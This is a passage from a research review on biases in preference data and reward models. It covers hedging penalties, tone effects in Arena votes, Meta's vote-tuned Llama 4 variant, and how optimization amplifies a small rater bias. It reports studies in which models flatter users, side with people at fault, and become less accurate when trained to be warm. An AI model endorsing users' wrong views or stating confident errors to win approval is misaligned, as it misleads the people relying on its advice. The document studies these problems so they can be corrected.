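Citations can make an answer look authoritative without any confident wording, but the evidence on how they affect raters conflicts. *Search Arena* (2025) analyzed votes between AI answers that draw on web searches and found that irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones. But voters in *SciArena* (2025), who compared answers about scientific literature, preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges of research answers preferred fewer citations overall and penalized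 mismatches between the text and the reference list. Judges can see such mismatches on the page, but they usually have to open a source to check whether it supports a claim. These judges still favored longer answers, by 21.4 points.

### Reward models that score doubt too low

A reward model can exaggerate raters' mild dislike of hedging. Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model, trained on the datasets they had searched, on phrases that might open an answer about a capital city. Plain phrases scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged phrases implies that the plain one would be preferred more than 99% of the time. Raters' preference for plain answers in the training data was far weaker, although real answers also differ in more than their opening words.

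In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached high or low confidence scores to otherwise identical answers. The reward models they tested consistently favored high confidence, even on answers that raters had rejected. Assistants also stated higher confidence after reinforcement learning or DPO than after SFT alone.

The bias persists in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the model that Zhou and colleagues had used and four recent ones that performed much better overall. All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front. When the researchers hedged only the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. Several of the newer models penalized long answers, apparently because their developers had overcorrected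 for an older bias toward length, but they were still biased against expressions of doubt.

To correct this, Leng and colleagues train the reward model further on copies of each answer with high and low confidence scores, so that it learns to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. In one test on school mathematics, an assistant trained with the corrected rewards had 6.44 points less calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) and 2.73 points higher accuracy than one trained the usual way. The method needs no new labels, but it treats the chosen answer as the one that deserves confidence. If raters chose a confident error, this training would teach the reward model to favor confidence in that error.

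Fein and colleagues instead change how finished reward models compute their scores. They compare a model's internal activity on hedged and direct versions of the same answers, find the average difference, and remove that component before the model produces a score. Afterwards, the models still scored direct answers higher on questions they had judged correctly, but scored hedged answers higher on questions they had got wrong. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The same technique failed on sycophancy because it couldn't reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems.

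Developers may still worry that users prefer decisive answers and mistake constant hedging for incompetence. In response, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that an assistant can flag only the doubtful part, such as one date or one line of code. Answer B does this by stating firmly that antibiotics don't treat colds and expressing doubt only about whether the user has one. Zhou and colleagues and Fein and colleagues tested reward models on answers that opened with doubt about everything that followed, so their results may overstate the penalty for a narrower hedge like B's.

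## Warm and validating answers in public votes and advice experiments

Answer A is both friendly and confident, so it could win a comparison on tone alone. Votes on Arena, called LMArena in 2025, are one way to check whether friendliness helps.

### Adjusting a ranking for tone

Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, but it gives a score to each model instead of each answer. To separate style from substance, it adds the differences in style between the two answers:

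P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB + w1z1 + w2z2 + …)))

Here sA and sB are the scores of the two models, each z is the difference between their answers on one feature of style, and each w is the weight of that feature. A regression estimates the scores and weights together. If a model wins mainly because it writes long answers, the weight for length accounts for most of those wins and the model's score falls.

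In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang first applied this adjustment to length and formatting. They divided the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so 20 extra words count for much more when both answers are short. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, the small model GPT-4o-mini dropped below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

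In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone as features in the ranking. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was instructed to ignore the user's message and sort each answer into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive. With these features included, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 fell, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

Tone mattered much less than length. The weight for length was 0.238, compared with 0.029 for a very positive tone, 0.015 for a positive one, −0.026 for a neutral one and −0.043 for a negative one. Emojis had a weight just below zero, so they didn't help an answer once the regression accounted for tone and length.

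The effect looks larger in the unadjusted win rates, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and positive answers beat them 59% of the time. But these figures also reflect which models wrote the answers and how long the answers were. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who ask a chatbot to insult them.

A tone label also doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. LMArena's example of a very negative answer is a blunt but correct reply to someone who asks when Egypt crossed the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. Its example of a negative answer gets a riddle about sisters wrong, so someone who voted against it could have been reacting to the mistake rather than the tone. LMArena acknowledges that positive answers may simply be better.

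The adjustment also does not separate warmth from agreement, since an answer that endorses a user's belief often sounds more positive than one that corrects it. Arena's voters favor agreement too, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the margin by which they favored it grew from 7.8 points when stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high.

### A version of Llama 4 made for voters

By the time Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it had entered a special version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, on LMArena, where it ranked second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users soon noticed the public version lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled style. When LMArena tested the public version, it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

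LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version, which gave longer and more heavily formatted answers in them. It also changed its policies and said, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted in Meta's defense that the rules had not specifically forbidden customized versions and that Meta had labeled this one as experimental.

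Adjusting for length and formatting lowered the experimental version only from second place to fifth, still far above the public version. Voters must have liked something else about it, which could have been its tone or better answers. The drop to 32nd also sounds larger than it was, because The Decoder found that many models' scores were very close. The episode is good evidence that a developer can gain votes by tuning a model for them, but it doesn't show that warmth was the reason.

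Arena has since found other influences on votes that have little to do with quality. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes two that Arena corrected for in May 2026, both in votes that users cast partway through a conversation. Voters favored the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if its developer had also made the model that wrote the earlier replies. In June, Arena launched a ranking of AI agents that relies on both votes and signs such as retries and expressions of disapproval.

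### Evidence that people prefer less humanlike answers

An earlier study that included Arena votes, *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025), reached nearly the opposite conclusion about warmth. It measured how human an answer sounds by using GPT-2, an old language model, to calculate whether the answer was more probable after "he said" or "she said" than after "it said". For example, "Hello!" is more probable after "she said", and computer code is more probable after "it said". The study measured warmth similarly, by comparing openings such as "the friend said" and "the stranger said".

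In all five preference datasets examined, including hh-rlhf and an early collection of Arena votes, the preferred answers sounded less human on average, as well as less warm and more distant. The largest difference was in PRISM, where preferred answers were about 4% less humanlike. In the Arena votes, the pattern held for every topic, even though answers about life advice were more humanlike overall. Greetings in PRISM were an exception, but the difference was not statistically significant.

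The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the measures capture different things. The *HumT DumT* score covers only the first 300 characters of an answer and rises with words such as "I", so openings like "No problem, I can help you with that!" score high. An answer can easily be encouraging without such an opening. Refusals and requests for clarification also tend to use the first person, and raters may reject those because they don't answer the question.

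Unlike LMArena's regression, Cheng and colleagues' comparison of answers to the same prompt did not adjust for which model wrote each answer. In several of their examples, the chattier answer came from a weaker model, such as an early Llama model compared with Claude or GPT-3.5. LMArena's regression is therefore the better guide to how tone affects votes between equally capable models.

*HumT DumT* also reports a more direct test, which used DPO to train Llama 3 on 500 pairs in which people had preferred the less humanlike answer. For each of 500 prompts, three people compared the retrained model's answer with the original's. The retrained model won 40% of these comparisons and the original won 36%, a gap that could be due to chance. Some participants liked the original for being "friendly" and "personable". Others found it wordy, and one disliked an AI implying that it was sorry when it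 couldn't feel anything.

These results are hard to reconcile with a general preference for warmth. A rater with a cold might appreciate A's good wishes or skip them to find out whether the tablets work.

### Advice that takes the user's side

A reply can comfort people without endorsing what they did, and endorsement seems to have the larger effect. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 models endorse a user's actions. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral.

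The researchers took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only cases where the community had judged the poster to be at fault. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. They also endorsed 47% of potentially harmful actions, including lying about when documents were sent and forging a supervisor's signature. On 3,027 general requests for advice, they endorsed the user's action 48% more than people did.

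The last two figures count only replies that explicitly took a side. The typical model did so for 885 of the 3,027 requests and 1,432 of the 6,560 statements about harmful actions, so the figures exclude most of its replies.

In their companion study, *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues tested whether models side with people Reddit users judged to be in the wrong because the models apply different moral standards. They retold conflicts from the other person's point of view. In 48% of cases, the models sided with both people, depending on who was asking, which a different but consistent moral standard can't explain.

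The *Science* study then tested the effects on 2,405 people in three experiments. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from Reddit and read a reply that endorsed or criticized their behavior. The first experiment also varied whether the reply was warm and humanlike or neutral and machinelike. The second varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past with a model for eight turns.

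The table gives the estimated effect of an endorsing reply compared with a critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
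| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who read endorsements became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated the advice more highly. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had read endorsements apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read criticism.

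Each participant saw either endorsing or critical replies, never both, so the effects are differences between groups. The study therefore shows that people rate endorsement more highly when it is all they see. This is most relevant to single ratings and to how often users come back. The study can't show which reply people would choose if they saw both. The endorsing replies were less likely to consider the other person's perspective, and a critical reply beside them might have made that omission obvious, but it might also have made the endorsement more attractive.

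The experiments also had no neutral reply, so some of the difference may come from people's dislike of criticism. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. The live chats were about participants' own conflicts, and nobody had established who was at fault, so the model may sometimes have been right to take their side. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of sycophancy because Reddit users had already judged them.

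This is closer to manipulation than a preference for a cheerful tone is. Participants often described the endorsing models as "objective" or "fair" when the models had only repeated the participants' own views. Those who believed an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who believed a person had, but it changed their judgments just as much. People may therefore be poor judges of how much such advice influences them, and developers would not learn of that influence from their ratings.

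### Training models to sound warmer

If raters reward warmth even slightly, preference training will make assistants warmer, which could affect their accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effect of warmth without using votes. They collected 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style while keeping the same facts and meaning. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models, ranging from a small Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

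The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four sets of test questions. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, compared with original error rates of 4% to 35%. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and narrowed to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

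To test agreement, the researchers added a false belief to each question, such as "I think the answer is London" to a question about the capital of France. The warm models' error rate was then 11 points higher than the originals'. It was already about 7 points higher without the false beliefs, so only around 4 points of the gap come from a greater tendency to adopt the user's belief, and the rest comes from a general loss of accuracy.

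Several controls support the view that warmth caused the additional errors. Most of the warm models did as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, although the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Simply instructing the original models to be warm also tended to increase errors, but less consistently.

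However, the warm style included validating language as well as empathy and informal wording. Some of the extra agreement may have come from teaching the models to approve of what users say, rather than from the change in tone. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the cold replies differed from the warm ones in more than warmth. The team instructed GPT-4o to preserve the facts in its rewrites but checked only 50 of them.

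Since no rater chose between answers, the experiment can't show that paired comparisons make models sycophantic, but it suggests an indirect way they could. If raters always preferred the friendlier of two correct answers, a model trained on their choices might still become less willing to correct people. One explanation from Ibrahim and colleagues is that people often soften the truth to be kind, so a model that learns from human writing may learn warmth and evasion together.

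### Keeping the correction in a warm answer

In the antibiotics pair, A is friendlier than B but also wrong. A developer could separate these two differences by writing a plain version of A and a warm version of B. The warm B could begin with sympathy for the user's cold and praise for checking before taking anything, then give the same correction just as firmly.

The first *Science* experiment tested all four combinations of tone and content. Tone had no significant effect on whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing an assistant's tone is unlikely to fix sycophancy, since a neutral endorsement misleads people about as much as a warm one. Friendliness also didn't noticeably weaken the criticism, which is encouraging for answers like B.

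There is less evidence that warmth makes a correction more popular. In that experiment, warmth had no significant effect on the perceived quality of replies. It reduced the endorsing replies' lead in perceived integrity by 0.57 points, but the true effect could be close to zero. Warmth may have made the critics seem more sincere or the flatterers less so. LMArena's weights suggest that a warm B would do slightly better than a plain one in public votes, but comments from *HumT DumT* participants suggest that it would also annoy some people.

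The most informative training pairs would match in tone and differ only in content, comparing the warm A with the warm B and the plain A with the plain B. Friendliness then could not explain a rater's choice, and a reward model could not learn it as a shortcut.

Training a model to reliably produce warm corrections is harder than writing one. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as responses from skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. They leave open whether either approach would work. The examples would need careful wording, because people can mistake a neutral reply for approval. If a model tells someone with a cold that it is natural to want to use up old tablets, this could sound like permission unless the correction follows immediately.

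## Judging answers in pairs or one at a time

Developers could match answers for tone in a small experiment, but they could hardly do so for hundreds of thousands of training pairs. It would be simpler to have raters score each answer separately instead of choosing between two. This would help only if raters give style more weight when they see two answers side by side. Neither Hosking and colleagues' experiment nor those in *Science* tested whether they do.

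### Restyling the losing answer

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats. The judges were language models, a small and a large version of both Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. In one format, the judge saw two answers and chose one or declared a tie. In the other, it scored each answer from 1 to 7 without seeing the other answer, and the researchers compared the scores.

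The first test used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six models. After a judge had picked a winner, OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote the losing answer to sound more confident, wordier or more flattering, with instructions not to change the facts or correct any mistakes. One original answer gets a puzzle about bus passengers wrong by claiming that 15 people boarded at the terminal, and the confident version calls this "indisputable". The judge then compared the answers again.

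The rewrite changed judges' verdicts about 35% of the time when they chose between two answers, and about 9% of the time when they scored answers one at a time. The three styles had almost identical effects, and the large models were no more resistant than the small ones. Tripathi and colleagues call the flattering style sycophancy, but it consists of courtesy and praise, such as thanking the user for an interesting problem, rather than agreement with a false belief.

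A changed verdict isn't necessarily a mistake, since nobody checked that the first one was right. There was also no neutral rewrite to show how often a judge would change its verdict after any rewording. Some rewrites changed more than tone. In a riddle about overtaking the runner in second place, the original answer wrongly says the user is now in first place. The confident version adds a reason for this, so a judge might have preferred it because it seemed better explained.

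A second test avoids most of these problems because a program could check which answer was better. It used 400 requests, each with three formatting instructions, such as writing in bullet points or including a certain word. The judges were told to assess only how well an answer followed the instructions. When both answers followed all three and differed only in style, the correct verdict was a tie. Judges declared a tie in 2% to 7% of these pairs when they compared the answers directly, but gave both answers the same score 85% to 93% of the time when they scored each one separately.

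Tripathi and colleagues also paired answers that followed all three instructions with answers that broke one, two or all of them. Judges usually identified the better answer in both formats, especially when the worse one broke several instructions. When the worse answer sounded more assertive, judges choosing between pairs became much less accurate, mainly when it broke only one or two instructions. Judges scoring answers one at a time remained about as accurate as before. This is the strongest result against judging in pairs, because here the judges chose answers that were demonstrably worse.

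The same weakness can distort rankings of models. When the researchers made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose sharply in a ranking based on paired comparisons and moved less in one based on scoring each answer separately. They recommend separate scores for checking whether an answer is correct or follows instructions. They consider forced choices poorly suited to data in which most answers are about equally good, because having to pick one exaggerates small differences.

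### How a rival answer can help or mislead

A judge who must choose between two equally good answers will find some reason to prefer one, and tone may be the only difference between them. A paired choice also doesn't record how good the answers were. If both answers tell someone with a cold to take antibiotics, one can still win, whereas scoring each separately as 1 out of 7 would show that neither was acceptable.

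But a second answer can also draw attention to an error. Someone who reads only answer A may never wonder whether antibiotics work on colds. A rater who also reads answer B will easily see that the two disagree, and B explains what is wrong with A. This helps only if the second answer gets the point right. Two answers from the same model will often share a mistake, and then comparing them doesn't reveal it.

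Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found evidence for both effects, again with AI judges. One dataset they used, LLMBar-Adversarial, pairs an answer that follows the user's instructions with a polished-looking one that doesn't. GPT-4o-mini picked the right answer 78% of the time when it scored each answer separately and 68% when it compared the two. The format made little difference for the stronger GPT-4o, which was right 88% of the time with separate scores and 86% with comparisons.

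On ordinary answers from MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched human judgments 69% of the time when it compared answers in pairs and 52% when it scored them one at a time. Part of this gap may come from the test itself, because people had also made their judgments by comparing answers.

Judges often noticed the flaw and chose the flawed answer anyway. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 correctly described the weaknesses of the answer the judge had picked. In one case, the user wanted a witty headline for an article about spinach and intelligence. The judge noted that "Spinach It To Win" might seem exaggerated, but still chose it over the headline that people had preferred. The judge had noticed the problem even with a second answer present, but had given it too little weight.

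As a remedy, the researchers have the judge assess each answer alone before comparing them. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the polished but faulty answers from 68% to 78%, though its agreement with people on MT-Bench fell from 67% to 64%. GPT-4o's scores changed by less than one percentage point on each test.

People may not share these weaknesses. In a small check in *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers with and without heavy formatting, and most of the AI judges favored the formatting more than the people did. However, Jeong and colleagues cite psychological research from the 1970s in which people comparing options directly often focused on superficial features. This research makes it plausible that people do the same when comparing AI answers, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

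### People using both formats

The closest comparison with human raters is *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023). People scored answers from Alpaca, an early open model, on a scale from 1 to 7 and separately chose between pairs of the same answers. The researchers then converted the scores into choices by counting the higher-scoring answer as the winner.

Judging answers in pairs gave a different result from judging them one at a time in about 60% of 500 comparisons. In 45% of comparisons, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and in 14% the two formats produced opposite winners. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one about two times out of three. Some of the differences were probably due to variation between raters, who often disagreed even when they used the same format.

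It isn't clear whether people judged answers better in pairs or one at a time. Bansal and colleagues describe one case that favors pairs, in which raters scored a denser answer higher but preferred the more accurate one when choosing between the two. In another case, people choosing between two answers liked the dense one and found the other dull, while people scoring them separately penalized the dense one for ignoring the instructions. Overall, the answers people chose in pairs were no longer than the ones they rejected, so they showed no sign of the preference for wordy answers that Tripathi and colleagues found in AI judges.

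The evaluation format also affected which training method seemed to work better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI judge's scores and another on its paired choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results in pairs, the model trained on choices improved the win rate against a reference model by 11.2 points and the one trained on scores improved it by 5.3. When people scored the answers separately, the improvements were 4.3 points for the model trained on choices and 5.0 for the one trained on scores. A developer who uses paired choices for both training and evaluation may therefore overestimate how much the assistant has improved.

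A study of professional translators gives better evidence that seeing a rival answer exposes errors. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had translators mark errors in translations shown one at a time and side by side. When two translations of a Chinese text contained the same error, translators marked it the same way in both 24% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 67% of the time if they saw them together. For English to German, the figures were 40% and 78%.

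The translators also marked a larger number of serious accuracy errors in the Chinese-to-English translations when they saw two at once. Part of the increase came from relabeling errors they had previously put in other categories, but a check of 50 passages found many errors they had missed before. The English-to-German translations showed no similar increase. The translators had done the single evaluations about a year earlier, so more experience could explain some of the improvement.

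Seeing two translations increased agreement most when the translators still had to mark the errors. For German, their agreement was 0.23 when they worked on single translations and 0.36 when they marked errors side by side, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When they only chose the better translation, it was 0.24. Much of the benefit may therefore come from examining both texts closely, which a quick choice between two chatbot answers doesn't require.

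In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings both by choosing between pairs and by scoring them one at a time. The experts agreed clearly more when they chose between pairs. Agreement on the resulting rankings was 0.80 with pairs and 0.70 with scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The gap tended to be larger for more subjective qualities. This result may not apply to written answers, because paintings have no factual errors to miss. Higher agreement also doesn't establish that the judgments are more accurate, since raters can agree because they share a bias.

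The studies also disagree about whether pairs discourage ties:

| Study and judges | Ties with single scores | Ties in paired choices |
|---|---|---|
| Tripathi and colleagues, AI judges, answers of equal quality | 85–93% | 2–7% |
| Bansal and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | 57% | 47% |
| Bansal and colleagues, people | 41% | 31% |
| Song and colleagues, translators, Chinese to English | 7% | 19% |
| Song and colleagues, translators, English to German | 7% | 16% |

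These differences depend heavily on how each study defined a tie. On a seven-point scale, two good answers will often both get a 6. Song and colleagues calculated each translation's score from the number and severity of its errors, so two translations seldom got the same score. For paired choices, Bansal and colleagues counted a tie whenever swapping the order of the answers changed GPT-3.5's choice. Tripathi and colleagues combined the judge's probabilities from both orders, which usually left a winner, so the 2–7% is partly a result of their method.

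None of these human studies changed an answer's tone while keeping its quality the same, so they can't show whether judging answers in pairs makes people more susceptible to a confident or flattering style. A direct test would randomly assign people to choose between answers like A and B or to score them separately, with A written confidently for some people and plainly for others. If judging in pairs does make people more susceptible, the confident wording would help A more among people who chose than among people who scored.

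### Whether raters would choose the same answer again

Preference training also assumes that a choice reflects a lasting preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 of the comparisons without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer 68% of the time.

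Strong preferences were more stable than weak ones. Participants repeated 74% of the choices they had marked "much better" and 59% of those they had marked "slightly better". With so few people and pairs, the gap could be due to chance, but the researchers left out the weaker preferences when they tested their reward model because they found them too unreliable.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when someone misreports their choice. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf and had to explain some of their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, with a heading identifying it as their choice. The answer they had chosen was no longer visible.

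Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none of their four. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier experiments had found it in people who chose between photographs of faces. One of Wu's participants chose an answer that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. After the swap, they praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", though it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

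This doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the swap came after participants had chosen and didn't affect their original labels. An ordinary rating interface also doesn't replace answers in this way. In 34.5% of the swaps, the explanation matched the answer the participant had originally chosen, so they seem to have remembered something about it even though they didn't report the change. Another 35.5% of explanations were too vague to match either answer, and only 21% clearly drew on the substituted one. Some participants may also have noticed a problem and assumed the website was faulty.

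Wu's results cast more doubt on written explanations. A developer might ask raters to justify their choices, hoping to learn whether they were responding to accuracy or charm. But some participants in Wu's study gave convincing reasons for a choice they had never made, so a sensible justification is weak evidence of why a rater chose an answer.

AI judges have a different problem, which is that they often give in to pressure to change their choice. Wu told 15 models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected, with their original replies still in view. Nine almost always corrected the mistake. But when Wu reported their choice accurately and urged them to reconsider, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

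Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that some ratings don't reflect any preference. They looked for people who had judged identical or very similar material more than once. In PRISM, one person scored the same AI greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, one person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two similar requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

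Both datasets use single ratings from 0 to 100, so paired comparisons didn't cause these inconsistencies. If anything, the inconsistencies are a reason not to replace choices with scores, since a greeting gives raters little basis for choosing between 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues also point to older psychological experiments in which people chose one option over another but gave the rejected option a higher score. Neither format simply records preferences people already had.

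In PluriHarms, inconsistent raters also affected the overall results. The less consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The raters were judging users' requests, so the percentage could be different for choices between answers.

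The new verdicts aren't necessarily better either. A rater who considers nearly everything dangerous can score every prompt near 100 and look consistent, while one who makes finer distinctions has more room to vary. Removing inconsistent raters may therefore remove raters who are more permissive as well as those who are careless. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

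### Changing what raters record

Scoring each answer separately would preserve some information that choosing between two answers loses, including whether both were bad. Raters would still find flattery attractive, as the ratings in the *Science* experiments showed. Raters also use scales differently from one another, and Bansal and colleagues' raters gave many answers a perfect 7, which makes it hard to tell good answers from excellent ones.

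Scores and choices can be used together. Zhao and colleagues ranked the paintings by the experts' choices, then used paintings whose scores the experts agreed on to place that ranking on a five-point scale. A developer could do something similar with a small set of carefully checked answers. This would show how each new answer ranks against the others and roughly whether it is good enough to use.

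If ties are allowed, raters don't have to choose a winner when two answers seem equally good, but they may rarely declare ties if the instructions discourage it. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), raters were told to mark two tutoring dialogues as equal only when absolutely necessary. Five raters made 600 judgments and declared only five ties.

Developers also need a way to use the ties. Bansal and colleagues dropped them before training because the usual loss only works on pairs with a winner, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes discarding pairs when the annotator could not tell which answer was preferred. This keeps arbitrary choices out of the data but also removes useful examples. If a warm and a plain version of answer B are equally good, a tie could train the reward model to give them the same score. Developers can train on ties directly with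 an extended version of the Bradley–Terry formula, which Zhao and colleagues used as a check.

An ordinary tie doesn't distinguish two excellent answers from two dangerous ones. A "both bad" option would, and a developer could then exclude both answers from training or ask an expert to write a better one. The option would be most useful when both answers repeat a popular misconception, since comparing them wouldn't reveal the error. But raters who share the misconception wouldn't choose "both bad", so such pairs would still need a fact-check.

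Recording how strongly raters prefer an answer could help developers decide which pairs to recheck. Wu's experiments with reward models suggest rechecking the close comparisons. Reversing 30% of the labels in hh-rlhf did far more damage when Wu chose the closest pairs than when he chose the clearest ones. These reversals exaggerate the effect of ordinary inconsistency, because an unsure rater will still pick the better answer some of the time. The result also doesn't show that strong preferences are correct.

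Overall accuracy may not reveal the damage from wrong labels. When Wu reversed a random 10% of labels, a small reward model's accuracy on held-out choices fell by only 0.9 points, but its preferred response changed in 11% of pairs. Repeating some comparisons checks the labels more directly. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were. They saw some pairs again in the opposite order, as well as pairs of identical responses that tested their attention. Their repeated scores never differed by more than one point on a five-point scale. This suggests that order had little effect, but similarity may be easier to judge consistently than quality.

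Developers can give less weight to people who answer inconsistently instead of removing them. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which collected people's preferences about how robots should behave, had participants judge 20 of 1,800 scenarios twice and gave more weight to those whose answers were more stable. This keeps more viewpoints in the data than filtering does, though it still favors people who judge by simple, fixed rules.

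Consistency checks catch guessing and carelessness, but they can't detect a bias that a rater applies every time. Someone who always picks the more flattering answer will pass a repeat test. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that shared working conditions such as prolonged stress could also push many raters' choices in the same direction, although they haven't tested this. To find such biases, a developer needs some pairs with a known correct answer, including pairs in which the wrong answer is more charming.

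The translation study suggests that the most promising format for human raters is to show them both answers and have them mark the errors in each before choosing. They can still compare the answers, but it is harder for them to choose on tone alone. Song and colleagues estimate that skipping the error marking saves about a third of the cost.

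## How optimization enlarges a small tilt in the choices

Whatever format a developer uses, some bias will remain in the choices, though most of the biases that researchers have measured look small. For example, when only one of two answers agreed inappropriately with the user, hh-rlhf's raters picked it 58% of the time. Shapira and colleagues explain how training can turn a bias of that size into a habit. In an analysis that appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, they trace the bias from the choices to the reward and then to the assistant's behavior.

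### From mixed pairs to a reward gap

The starting model's possible answers to the antibiotics prompt either endorse the tablets, like A, or correct the user, like B. The reward gap is the average score of the endorsements minus the average score of the corrections. Only mixed pairs, with one answer of each kind, determine this gap. Comparing two endorsements or two corrections can show which answer people like better, but not whether they prefer endorsement to correction.

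For each mixed pair, the Bradley–Terry formula converts the endorsement's win rate, P, into a difference in scores, the log-odds ln(P / (1 − P)). Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward gap equals the average of these log-odds over all mixed pairs, weighted by how often the starting model would produce each pair. If the average is positive, the reward favors agreement on that prompt.

A reward model with this bias can favor agreement with the user whether they call a policy a disaster or a triumph. Balancing the opinions in a dataset therefore won't remove the bias.

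The proof assumes that raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, that the developer has unlimited data, and that the reward model can give any answer any score. A second theorem allows for some error. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time in every mixed pair, and the reward model's predicted win rates all lie between 10% and 90%. The theorem guarantees a gap in favor of agreement as long as the predictions are off by less than about 3.6 percentage points on average.

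The theorems also treat each prompt separately, whereas a real reward model generalizes from one prompt to another, as in the earlier example of 1,000 pairs. Its scores for responses to the antibiotics prompt therefore depend on more than raters' choices on that prompt.

### How the gap grows

During training, a penalty keeps the assistant close to the starting model. A weaker penalty allows stronger optimization, and Shapira and colleagues call the strength of optimization β. In the ideal case, training multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(β × score), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

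The effect is easiest to follow if all endorsements have one score and all corrections have another:

odds of agreement after training = odds before training × exp(β × reward gap)

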